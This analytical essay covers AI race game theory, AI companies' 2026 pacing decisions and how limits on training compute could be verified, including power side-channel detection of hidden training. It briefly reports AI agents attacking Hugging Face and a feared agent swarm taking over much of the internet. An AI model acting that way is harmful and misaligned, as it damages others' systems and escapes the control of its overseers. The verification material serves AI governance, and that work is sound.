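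The table shows the chance of disaster for *µ* = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the danger grows with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of how capable each team is. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions. The researchers suggest that teams merge, build trust, or work on kinds of AI where recklessness brings little advantage.

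But every team in their model has to build an AI. None can drop out and spend its resources on something else, which is what supporters of redirection are asking for.

### When racing pays

In a simpler game that includes that choice, two players, who could be firms or countries, each decide whether to redirect their compute to human welfare or race for general AI. Redirecting is worth 20, but a player who redirects while the other races loses 60 and ends up with −40. A player who races alone gains 100, and if both race, each gains 50. If the race causes a catastrophe, both players get −400 instead.

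Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% with one racer and 8% with two, because two racers hurry more. A lone racer has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75, and the player left behind has an expected payoff of 0.95 × (−40) − 0.05 × 400 = −58. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.92 × 50 − 0.08 × 400 = 14.

Racing is then the better choice whatever the other player does. It yields 75 instead of 20 against a player who redirects, and 14 instead of −58 against one who races. So both race and get 14 each, although they would have got 20 each by redirecting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions don't solve it, because each player would still be better off racing even after both had sincerely agreed to stop.

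With higher risks the same payoffs produce a different game.

| Risk with one racer / with two | Choice | Payoff if the rival redirects | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% / 5% | Redirect | 20 | −50.8 |
| | Race | 85 | 27.5 |
| 5% / 8% | Redirect | 20 | −58 |
| | Race | 75 | 14 |
| 20% / 30% | Redirect | 20 | −112 |
| | Race | 0 | −85 |
| 40% / 60% | Redirect | 20 | −184 |
| | Race | −100 | −220 |

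At 20% and 30%, each player does best by copying the other, so joint redirection and joint racing are both stable, and the players could end up in either. At 40% and 60%, redirecting is better whatever the rival does, so no agreement is necessary. At 3% and 5% there is no dilemma either, because the players do better when both race than when both redirect.

Racing alone stops being worthwhile when 100 − 500*p* falls to 20, at a risk *p* of 16%. That threshold depends on the invented payoffs. If a catastrophe counted as −900, the threshold would be 8%. If it counted as only −100, perhaps because a firm's owners ignored the harm to everyone else, the threshold would be 40%. A firm may therefore be willing to race at a risk that its government or employees would refuse.

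Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, drew the same lesson from slightly different games. In her games, a player loses 1 unit by building, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player, and each player loses 10 in a catastrophe. If there is no risk of catastrophe, this is an ordinary arms race. If building always destroys everything, it becomes what she calls a suicide race, which nobody has a reason to enter. At a 50% risk, each player wants to do whatever the other does. With her payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile at a 45% risk, compared with 16% in the earlier game. She stresses that all such numbers are made up, and that it is therefore far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race.

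Which game the players are in depends on what they believe about the risk, and their beliefs may differ. Suppose that one firm puts the risks at 5% and 8% and its rival puts them at 20% and 30%. The first firm will race whatever its rival does. The rival knows this and, by its own estimates, expects −112 if it holds back and −85 if it races, so it races too. One optimistic firm is therefore enough to start a race that the other thinks is terrible for both.

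Even players who are worried about catastrophe need some trust in each other to redirect their computing resources. With risks of 20% and 30%, a player does better by redirecting only if they are more than 57% sure that the other will too. Below that, the fear of being left behind outweighs the fear of catastrophe. Talking can help in this game because both players prefer that both redirect, and each only needs to be confident enough that the other will. In the game with risks of 5% and 8%, talking doesn't help unless it changes a player's beliefs or the payoff from racing.

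Restraint could also survive if the two players faced the 5% and 8% game every year. Each could redirect for as long as the other did, and race forever after a betrayal. Betrayal would bring 75 instead of 20 in the first year, and 14 instead of 20 in every later year. Players gain by keeping the bargain if they value next year's payoff at about 90% or more of this year's. The strategy suits small steps that rivals can observe, such as delaying one training run. It works much less well near the end of the race, because a player who expects to win outright may not care what the other does next year.

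Grace adds that a competitor's safety work may also make its rival's AI safer, which this game leaves out. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into speed and nothing into safety, but half of the other player's safety work carries over to the rival. The other player does best to work on safety as hard as it can, even though it will certainly lose the race, because losing to a fairly safe rival is better than winning recklessly.

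In the game with redirection, safety research that helps a rival can also give that rival a new reason to race. Suppose the player who redirects also does research that cuts a lone racer's risk from 20% to 12%. Being left behind is then worth about −83, slightly better than the −85 from joining the race, so holding back is the better response to a rival that races. But racing alone is now worth 40 to the rival, twice as much as redirecting.

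### What AI companies did in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Its new policy dropped the promise. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a law or a treaty, but that neither had come. He also thought a company that stopped training while others went ahead would lose credibility when it talked about risks.

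Kaplan's reasoning fits the game well. In three of the four versions in the table, a player whose rival races does better by racing too, including one version in which both players would much rather stop. Anthropic still promises to keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals, much as a leader in Armstrong's model can be only as careful as its lead allows. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer complained that Anthropic says it "cannot" make certain commitments when it means it will not. He has a point, because a firm that feared catastrophe enough would hold back whatever its rivals did.

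The old pledge also put pressure on staff to understate the models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, according to Holden Karnofsky, one of the people who first proposed such policies. A promise to stop at a certain level of danger gives people a reason to avoid concluding that a model has reached it.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and error), slowed other development and suspended work on its next model, Astra, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. No rival had agreed to stop as well. The pause shows that a company will hold back alone for a time when its own system has just caused damage, but holding back because of a danger nobody has yet seen is harder.

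Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had become convinced AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that, he feared, a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but he believed that an extra year or two to study present models could greatly reduce the risk.

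His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two require cooperation from others.

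International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators too. But the companies kept launching products. In the second week of October alone, Anthropic released a cheaper Claude model, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface and Google announced an agent for office work. These launches are weak evidence about the promise to slow down, because the companies had probably trained the underlying models months earlier, but they do show that the companies didn't want to give up customers in the meantime.

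### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first and longest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a 12-month lead.

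UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to safety and security, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay. All these changes took place within an AI company, so they slowed AI development without moving resources to other fields, and medicine gained nothing from them directly.

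The delay is also small compared with the company's pace. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the more basic question of how an outsider could know that the delay took place. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month to investors in October, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in that document that safety measures could slow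 its progress relative to competitors.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Competition would hardly be an obstacle to restraint if delays reliably raised a company's value, but this rise doesn't establish that they do. Tech Trenches points out that funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Shareholders may also have judged that a six-week delay would cost very little.

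In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. In the game, the first reason corresponds to the −40 for a player left behind, which an enforceable agreement would remove. The other two reasons would remain under any agreement. Someone who thinks the risk with two racers is below about 6.7% should prefer a race to joint redirection even if they could trust every rival.

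In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Dario Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everybody. His answer would show whether competition keeps him from pausing or whether he would go on building general AI without it. Anthropic offered earlier in 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same, which suggests that competition affects at least how fast it moves.

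Amodei uses the idea of a "race to the top" to defend building general AI while warning about it. A leading company adopts a good safety practice, job candidates and customers reward the company for it, and other companies copy the practice. He says rivals became much more interested in a practice after a few job candidates told them it was why they chose Anthropic. thezvi replies that a company that leads the race to set an example also pushes the others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though with less influence. The strategy reduces risk only if the benefit of better practices outweighs the harm from the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

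By November, Amodei no longer relied only on setting an example. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies could use new models to build their successors. He thinks only a law can make every company comply. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. A law of this kind would put any company that raced alone at a disadvantage, instead of asking each company to choose a losing option.

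### Why governments matter more than the firms' promises

If American companies agreed among themselves to slow down, a court could treat the agreement as a conspiracy between competitors to restrict output, which antitrust law forbids. Holland & Knight, a law firm, thinks existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection and that companies may need a new exemption from Congress.

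Users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini are suing the developers, arguing that an agreement to slow down makes their paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*. The plaintiffs accept that safety may require a pause, but they object to companies replacing their individual responsibility with a private agreement. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption to start work on common safety rules.

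President Trump rejected a slowdown and said the fear of AI taking over was made up, Finance.ua reports. If he means this, he believes he is in one of the games where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a promise from China would not change his decision. That decision would change only if he or a successor judged the danger differently. His refusal also weakens the companies' promises, because those promises depend on the government for the exemption and for any law that would bind companies that haven't signed up.

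China has not offered to slow down either. Its state media criticised Amodei's proposal to hold talks with China while continuing to limit the sale of advanced chips to it. *China Daily* pointed out that he openly wanted to widen the American lead, and its writers compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. Asking a rival to stay behind is likely to raise the enmity *e* in Armstrong's model. In the model's table, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 makes disaster more likely in every case.

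The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. In a note to his second essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline doesn't limit either country's compute, but it could matter if both governments came to see the danger as high. Each would then need only moderate confidence in the other, and people who already report accidents to each other are better placed to build that confidence. The hotline can't stop the race while either government thinks the danger is imaginary, though the reports might eventually change that opinion.

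How much of its lead over China the United States would lose in a slowdown depends on how far the slowdown went. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would shift the race by perhaps 1–2%. If a 2% loss came entirely out of compute, the advantage would fall from 10 times to 9.8. That is a good answer to people who cite China to oppose every safety rule. It doesn't cover a halt by one country alone, which would eventually use up any lead, but according to the essay, most people who want a pause want both countries to take part.

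### Technologies that people held back

The game may also make restraint look rarer than it is. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have developed far more slowly than they could have, or hardly at all, because they worried about safety or ethics. These include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against one kind of streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. In the 1970s, researchers who had learned to splice DNA halted their own experiments until they had agreed on rules.

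Grace's most useful example is the genetic modification of people. A country that allowed it might gain an advantage over others, yet hardly any country pursues it, and this restraint did not require a treaty. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace concludes that countries with different cultures often arrive at similar limits on their own, through shared moral views and fear of disgrace.

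She also doubts that economic forces are as strong as people assume, since a huge potential benefit doesn't always make people hurry. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful. They are weaker evidence about general AI, because most of these technologies would have brought benefits slowly and let latecomers catch up. No country expected human cloning to make it the dominant world power, for example. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, since states did expect a decisive advantage from them, and several built them. The later agreements to stop their spread were an achievement, but they came after the first race was over. Companies that expect a return have also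 already invested hundreds of billions of dollars in general AI, whereas nobody had invested in penicillin in 1928.

Grace's best argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that people all over the world avoid eating sand without any treaty because they know it would do them no good. If general AI were clearly likely to kill its makers, evidence of this would achieve most of what an agreement would. In the game, such evidence would move the players from the dilemma at 5% and 8% to one of the games in which restraint is stable. A convincing demonstration of danger might then do more than a pledge. The Hugging Face attack moved Amodei in that direction, but it didn't convince Trump.

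The strep vaccine is also a warning for supporters of redirection, because restraint there lasted about 30 years and let disease continue. A society can hold back a beneficial technology by the same means as a dangerous one, so being capable of restraint doesn't guarantee that it will use restraint well.

### Redirecting a share alone

The game offers only two choices, but a firm that moves a small share of its compute to medicine can stay in the race with the rest. A firm can adopt this partial version of the proposal without its rivals' consent. Suppose a developer takes a year to go from one model to the next, and its speed is proportional to its compute. Giving away 1% would then delay the next model by less than four days, compared with the six weeks that Anthropic gave up. A leader three months ahead could in theory give away a fifth of its compute before a rival caught up. A company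 in second place has no such lead and may feel that it can't spare even 1%.

Governments and philanthropists already set some compute aside for science. The British government put £225 million (about $300 million) into Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened at the University of Bristol in 2025 with 5,448 AI chips. Biohub, the biomedical research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, announced the same year that it would expand its computing cluster to 10,000 chips by 2028. At $30,000 each, those chips would also cost $300 million. Together, the two projects come to less than 0.1% of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

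The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has mostly given money. According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, it planned to award $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits in 2025, up from $7.5 million in 2024. The four companies spend $40.5 million about every half hour. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but it set no date for spending the money. The four companies spend that much in less than two weeks.

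Nearly all of this adds to world spending on AI chips and research without taking anything away from general AI. While chips are scarce, each one that goes to Bristol is unavailable to another buyer that year, but that buyer may be a bank or another university. Over time, chip makers respond to extra orders by producing more. Scientists benefit either way, and the development of general AI continues at almost the same speed.

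The foundation's money is tied even more closely to general AI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about a quarter of the company, and most of the foundation's wealth comes from that stake. It can give more to medicine if OpenAI does well in the race to build general AI, and might have little to give if OpenAI drops out.

Compute moves away from general AI only when a developer gives up chips it would otherwise have used for general AI. A company with a million chips could match Biohub's planned cluster by giving 1% of them to biologists. It could do this whatever its competitors decided, and still use the other 990,000 chips to train and run general models.

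## Whether limits on the use of compute can be enforced

Nobody has to check on a company that voluntarily gives chips to biologists. But if a law or treaty capped the compute for general AI, or required some of it to go to medicine, someone would have to check whether companies were complying, and would need something to measure.

### Why compute is easier to govern than software

An AI model is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate for almost nothing and send abroad in minutes, and a new idea for training models spreads even more easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern. Governments can detect large AI projects, which often need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. They can deny someone chips more easily than ideas. They can count chips and the operations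 those chips perform, and few firms take part in making them.

Aguirre writes that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design the hardware. A rule binding these firms would affect nearly every buyer of new chips.

The chips could help with enforcement too. Each can hold a secret key with which it signs messages. If a regulator sends a chip a message and gets the signed reply within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away, because the signal must travel both ways and can't go faster than light. A chip could also stop working after a licensed number of operations, or connect only to an approved group of chips. Aguirre thinks present chips contain the hardware for a first version of such controls.

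In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely separate ways to check compliance with such agreements: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They think states could eventually rely on these methods, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology. The working paper, from the think tank RAND, has not been formally peer reviewed.

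### Two proposed limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained an early draft of a worldwide moratorium. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk.

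The United States and China would lead the MIRI agreement. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could receive at most 10²³ operations of further training, and people could keep using them as they are.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered building open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The limit on unregistered clusters would therefore help enforce the limit on training.

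Aguirre proposes much higher limits. Developers would report training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and runs above 10²⁷ would be illegal. He would also prohibit any AI system from running faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. His totals include all the computation that contributed to a model, so if a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, the small model's total includes the large one's training.

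The table applies the training limits to some models discussed earlier.

| Training run | Operations | MIRI draft | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Below 10²² | No permission needed | No report needed |
| DNA model with 28 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempt | No report needed |
| Chatbot with 100 billion parameters | 6 × 10²⁴ | Banned | No report needed |
| A run 100 times the DNA model's size | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Banned unless exempt | Report needed |

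AlphaFold's place in the table is based on Aguirre's statement that it used a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. AlphaFold could have reached 10²² only if GPT-4 had used 10²⁷, which is more than any model had used by early 2025.

The higher cap would allow present medical models, but also many chatbots. The lower cap would treat the DNA model and the chatbot alike, because their training compute differs by less than a factor of four. The MIRI draft relies on exemptions to separate them. A technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considers safe. It could also let a medical training run exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision, or approve a smaller one by default, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

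Redirecting computing resources to human welfare requires closer inspection than enforcing a cap with exemptions. Inspectors can enforce the cap by confirming that a data centre is not training a general model, whether its chips are being used for medicine or for rendering films. To enforce a duty to use the chips for medicine, they would also have to establish what the chips are being used for.

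### What inspectors could learn about a medical run

Under the MIRI draft, governments would register the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The register would show who could carry out a large training run and how large it could be. But it would not distinguish a cancer institute's thousand chips from a chatbot company's, because it would not record what the chips are used for.

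Reports on large training runs are more informative. Scher and colleagues propose that developers give the technical body the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total operations before starting a run. Its staff could easily distinguish trillions of letters of DNA from text collected from the internet. They could also request copies of the model during training and test whether it only predicts the effects of mutations, for example, or can also write prose like a chatbot.

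These tests are informative only if the code and data in the report are the ones that produced the model. Baker and colleagues suggest checking this by rerunning parts of the training on a small computer that both sides trust and comparing the results. This would establish whether they did, but the inspectors would still have to decide whether the model counts as medical. A language model trained on medical journals and patients' records might still have fairly general abilities.

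Monitoring could also expose patients' records, because the technical body's staff would get supervised access to all the data in a monitored run. The MIRI draft requires a log of their access and safeguards against copying or leaks. A hospital might still refuse to show them its records, and the technical body could then reject the run. Baker and colleagues favour technology that lets inspectors check facts about data without seeing it, but much of it needs further work.

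Visits to data centres can establish how many chips are there, whether they match the register and whether the power meters cover all the cables. With the meters, inspectors can estimate how much computing took place:

*N* = ∫ *P*(*t*) *e*(*t*) d*t*,

where *N* is the number of operations, *P* is the power the chips draw and *e* is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy. Suppose that 1,000 chips draw 700 watts each for 30 days and perform 7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. They use 1.8 × 10¹² joules and perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just over the MIRI limit. But *e* depends on the kind of work. The same meter reading can therefore mean one number of operations if the chips were training a model and another if they were running one.

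Power readings also give evidence about the kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current to a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software sorted the recordings into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters.

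Even an accuracy of 97% would produce many false alarms if illegal training were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are training a model illegally and the software errs 3% of the time on every kind of work. It would flag 97 of the 100, but it could also flag 297 of the others, so about three in four alarms could be false. A second reading of the flagged chips would raise the share of correct alarms to about 91% if its errors were independent of the first reading's. They may not be, since the software could misclassify an unusual medical program every time.

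Measuring a whole building is harder than measuring one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the reading from a single power meter as the sum of one main training run and a background of smaller ones. This background has weak rhythms that resemble the one an inspector is looking for. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses readings that chips already report to software, so inspectors would not have to attach a probe to each one.

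Neither method can show what a computation is for. Training is classified the same way whether the model is a chatbot or a model of DNA, and running a model is classified the same way whether the question comes from an oncologist or an advertiser. Physical simulation of molecules is the easiest medical work to distinguish, because it isn't AI. Even then, the power trace shows only that the chip isn't doing AI, and an inspector would need to see the program to know that it was simulating a drug.

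Baker and colleagues list several ways to check such non-AI work. Inspectors could read the code or study how data moves between chips, or the owner could run the program on ordinary processors. If the work isn't secret, the owner can show it to the inspectors, which would suit a university that publishes its simulations better than a drug company that wants to keep its molecules from competitors.

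Staff are probably the best source of information about what computing is being used for, because engineers usually know whether they are studying tumours or building a chatbot. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and inspectors could interview them privately and compare their accounts with the company's reports. Baker and colleagues note that governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes with little preparation, though nobody knows how reliable these would be if a state chose its staff for loyalty.

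The partial version of the proposal needs much less checking than a worldwide ban. A funder who buys a million chip-hours for cancer researchers can ask the researchers whether they got them and what they produced. The funder doesn't need to know what the data centre's other chips are used for. Enforcing a worldwide ban requires evidence that nobody is training a forbidden model, which is far harder to obtain.

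### How a fixed threshold erodes

Limits on training compute are a substitute for limits on ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training it. The substitute is imperfect because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations.

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of *k* each year, a result that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*k*ⁿ after *n* years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 for *k*, and Aguirre cites 2.5 for image recognition. The table also includes a *k* of 6 to show the effect of faster progress. Each row starts with a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today.

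| Yearly improvement | Operations needed in five years | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ | Years until it fits under 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1 × 10²³ | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Threefold | 4 × 10²² | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1.3 | 3.9 |

Differences in the yearly rate compound, so after five years the sixfold rate leaves a requirement about 80 times smaller than the 2.5-fold rate does. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

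MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year, developers could by now train an equally good model within the limit.

The limit on unregistered clusters weakens in the same way. To give the same assurance at a threefold annual rate, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one after about two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

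Both proposals allow a regulator to lower the threshold each year, but a lower threshold would cover more medical work. To offset five years of threefold annual progress, Aguirre's cap would have to fall from 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁴, which is still above the total for the DNA model. If progress were sixfold a year, the cap would have to fall to 1.3 × 10²³, far below that total. Lowering the cap would restrict less medical work if the same improvements also allowed medical models to be trained with less compute, as some probably would.

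Scher and colleagues would also restrict research to slow the erosion of the limits. They would ban research that might lead to superintelligence and let developers use only approved techniques in training runs above 10²² operations. They think governments could keep track of such research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. They say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the limits last.

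Proponents of the restrictions hope they will do almost no harm outside AI. That may be optimistic for medicine, because protein models and chatbots can benefit from the same improvements in training. A biologist who invented a better method for learning from DNA might have to wait for a technical body to approve it before using it in a large training run. If so, redirecting compute would give medical AI more chips, but researchers would have fewer new methods for using them.

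The longer a halt lasts, the harder a fixed compute limit is to maintain. In one case Bostrom calculated, the best delay before launching superintelligence was 9.4 years. If training became three times more efficient each year, it would be about 30,000 times more efficient by the end of that delay. To remain as strict, the 10²⁴ limit would have to fall to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 16 H100s could perform in little over half an hour. Progress would presumably slow during a halt, since researchers could no longer test ideas in large runs, but it would have to slow a great deal for a fixed limit to last a decade. Aguirre concedes that if the image-recognition trend applied to the most capable systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long." He defends his plan mainly as a way to gain time.

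### Liability for general systems

Aguirre also proposes a rule based on a system's characteristics rather than how much compute it used. Anyone who built or operated a highly autonomous, general and capable AI would face strict, joint and several liability for the harm it caused. Strict liability means victims don't have to prove carelessness. Joint and several liability means each responsible company is answerable for the full harm, and the companies settle among themselves who pays what. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

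A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A government agency or an auditor it had approved would judge the evidence. The maker of a protein model could qualify easily, while the maker of an autonomous general agent would have to prove that the agent was safe or risk ruin.

This arrangement is better suited to redirecting compute than a cap is in one respect. The developer has a reason to demonstrate a system's purpose, so inspectors don't have to discover it. The arrangement also makes narrow medical systems cheaper to insure than general ones, which might attract investors. But narrow advertising systems would get the same advantage, so the rule gives nobody a particular reason to choose medicine.

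Its protection also depends partly on compute. Developers could claim ordinary liability for any model whose training stayed under a threshold of at most a tenth of the caps, or 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would fit under that threshold in about two years, so the threshold would have to fall as well.

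Lawsuits come after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to sue. Aguirre therefore wants courts to be able to stop dangerous projects in advance. He sees liability as a measure governments could adopt quickly while they set up a licensing system. Under that system, even a narrow tool could need strict review if it was dangerous enough, as an expert system for virology would be.

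### How enforcement could backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could do more harm than good. Several of them concern enforcement.

One risk is that the work continues elsewhere, in secret or in the states that cooperate least. Scher and colleagues accept that partial agreements would not last. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries alone might gain a couple of years. They propose offering other states security and access to AI for permitted uses, and denying chips to those that refuse to join. Denying them new chips is plausible because so few firms make them. To control chips already in use, governments would first have to find them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be easier for large data centres than for small ones.

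Another danger is an exemption for national security. Bostrom fears that it would move AI work from companies to armed forces, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses. The MIRI draft would bind governments as well as companies, and Bostrom agrees that an international ban with effective verification might avoid the problem. But governments would probably be least willing to admit inspectors to military laboratories, so this part of an agreement might be the hardest to negotiate.

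Medical computing could also lead states to make honest but mistaken accusations of cheating. Suppose that inspectors assume chips work at 50% of their top speed, which is common in AI training. They would expect about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations from 1,000 chips over 30 days. A laboratory simulating molecules might reach only 20%, because its chips spend more time moving data, and could then account for only 5 × 10²³. The unexplained 8 × 10²³ operations would be nearly enough for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the expected figure on what similar programs achieve in practice and helping owners to use their chips more efficiently. Inspectors would need such figures for many kinds of medical program.

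Bostrom's most serious worry about enforcement is that a system strong enough to maintain a pause could move the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central data centres and the tracking of researchers, but reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. They would limit abuse by giving the authorities narrow powers, making their work transparent and sharing control between countries. The comparison is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon and think its owners could control it. For anyone who doubts either, the surveillance would bring less benefit.

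Aguirre replies instead that a cap would affect only a few large companies, and that regulators could enforce it by counting operations without seeing any data or models. This is a good defence of a cap but a weaker one of compulsory redirection, because inspectors can't tell what a computation is for by counting its operations. The more precisely a law specified medical use, the more code, data and private questions the authorities would have to see.

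### Whether medical use removes the compute overhang

Bostrom also warns of a compute overhang. If chips and research methods keep improving during a pause, developers could combine both gains as soon as it ends. AI might then advance in a sudden jump, before anyone had experience with the systems in between.

The owner of chips used for medical work could switch them back to training general models. Suppose a medical data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. If it switched to training a general model, it would perform 10²⁵ operations in about two days and 10²⁷ in under eight months. Starting with an idle data centre of the same size would save only the time needed to stop the medical work.

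Medical use could make the overhang last longer. Servers last about six years, so a stock of idle chips would lose most of its value if nobody replaced them. A successful medical programme would pay for replacements and keep chip factories in business. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, a country that wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using present AI, and they hope that inspection and a willingness to enforce the rules will make up for the shorter warning time.

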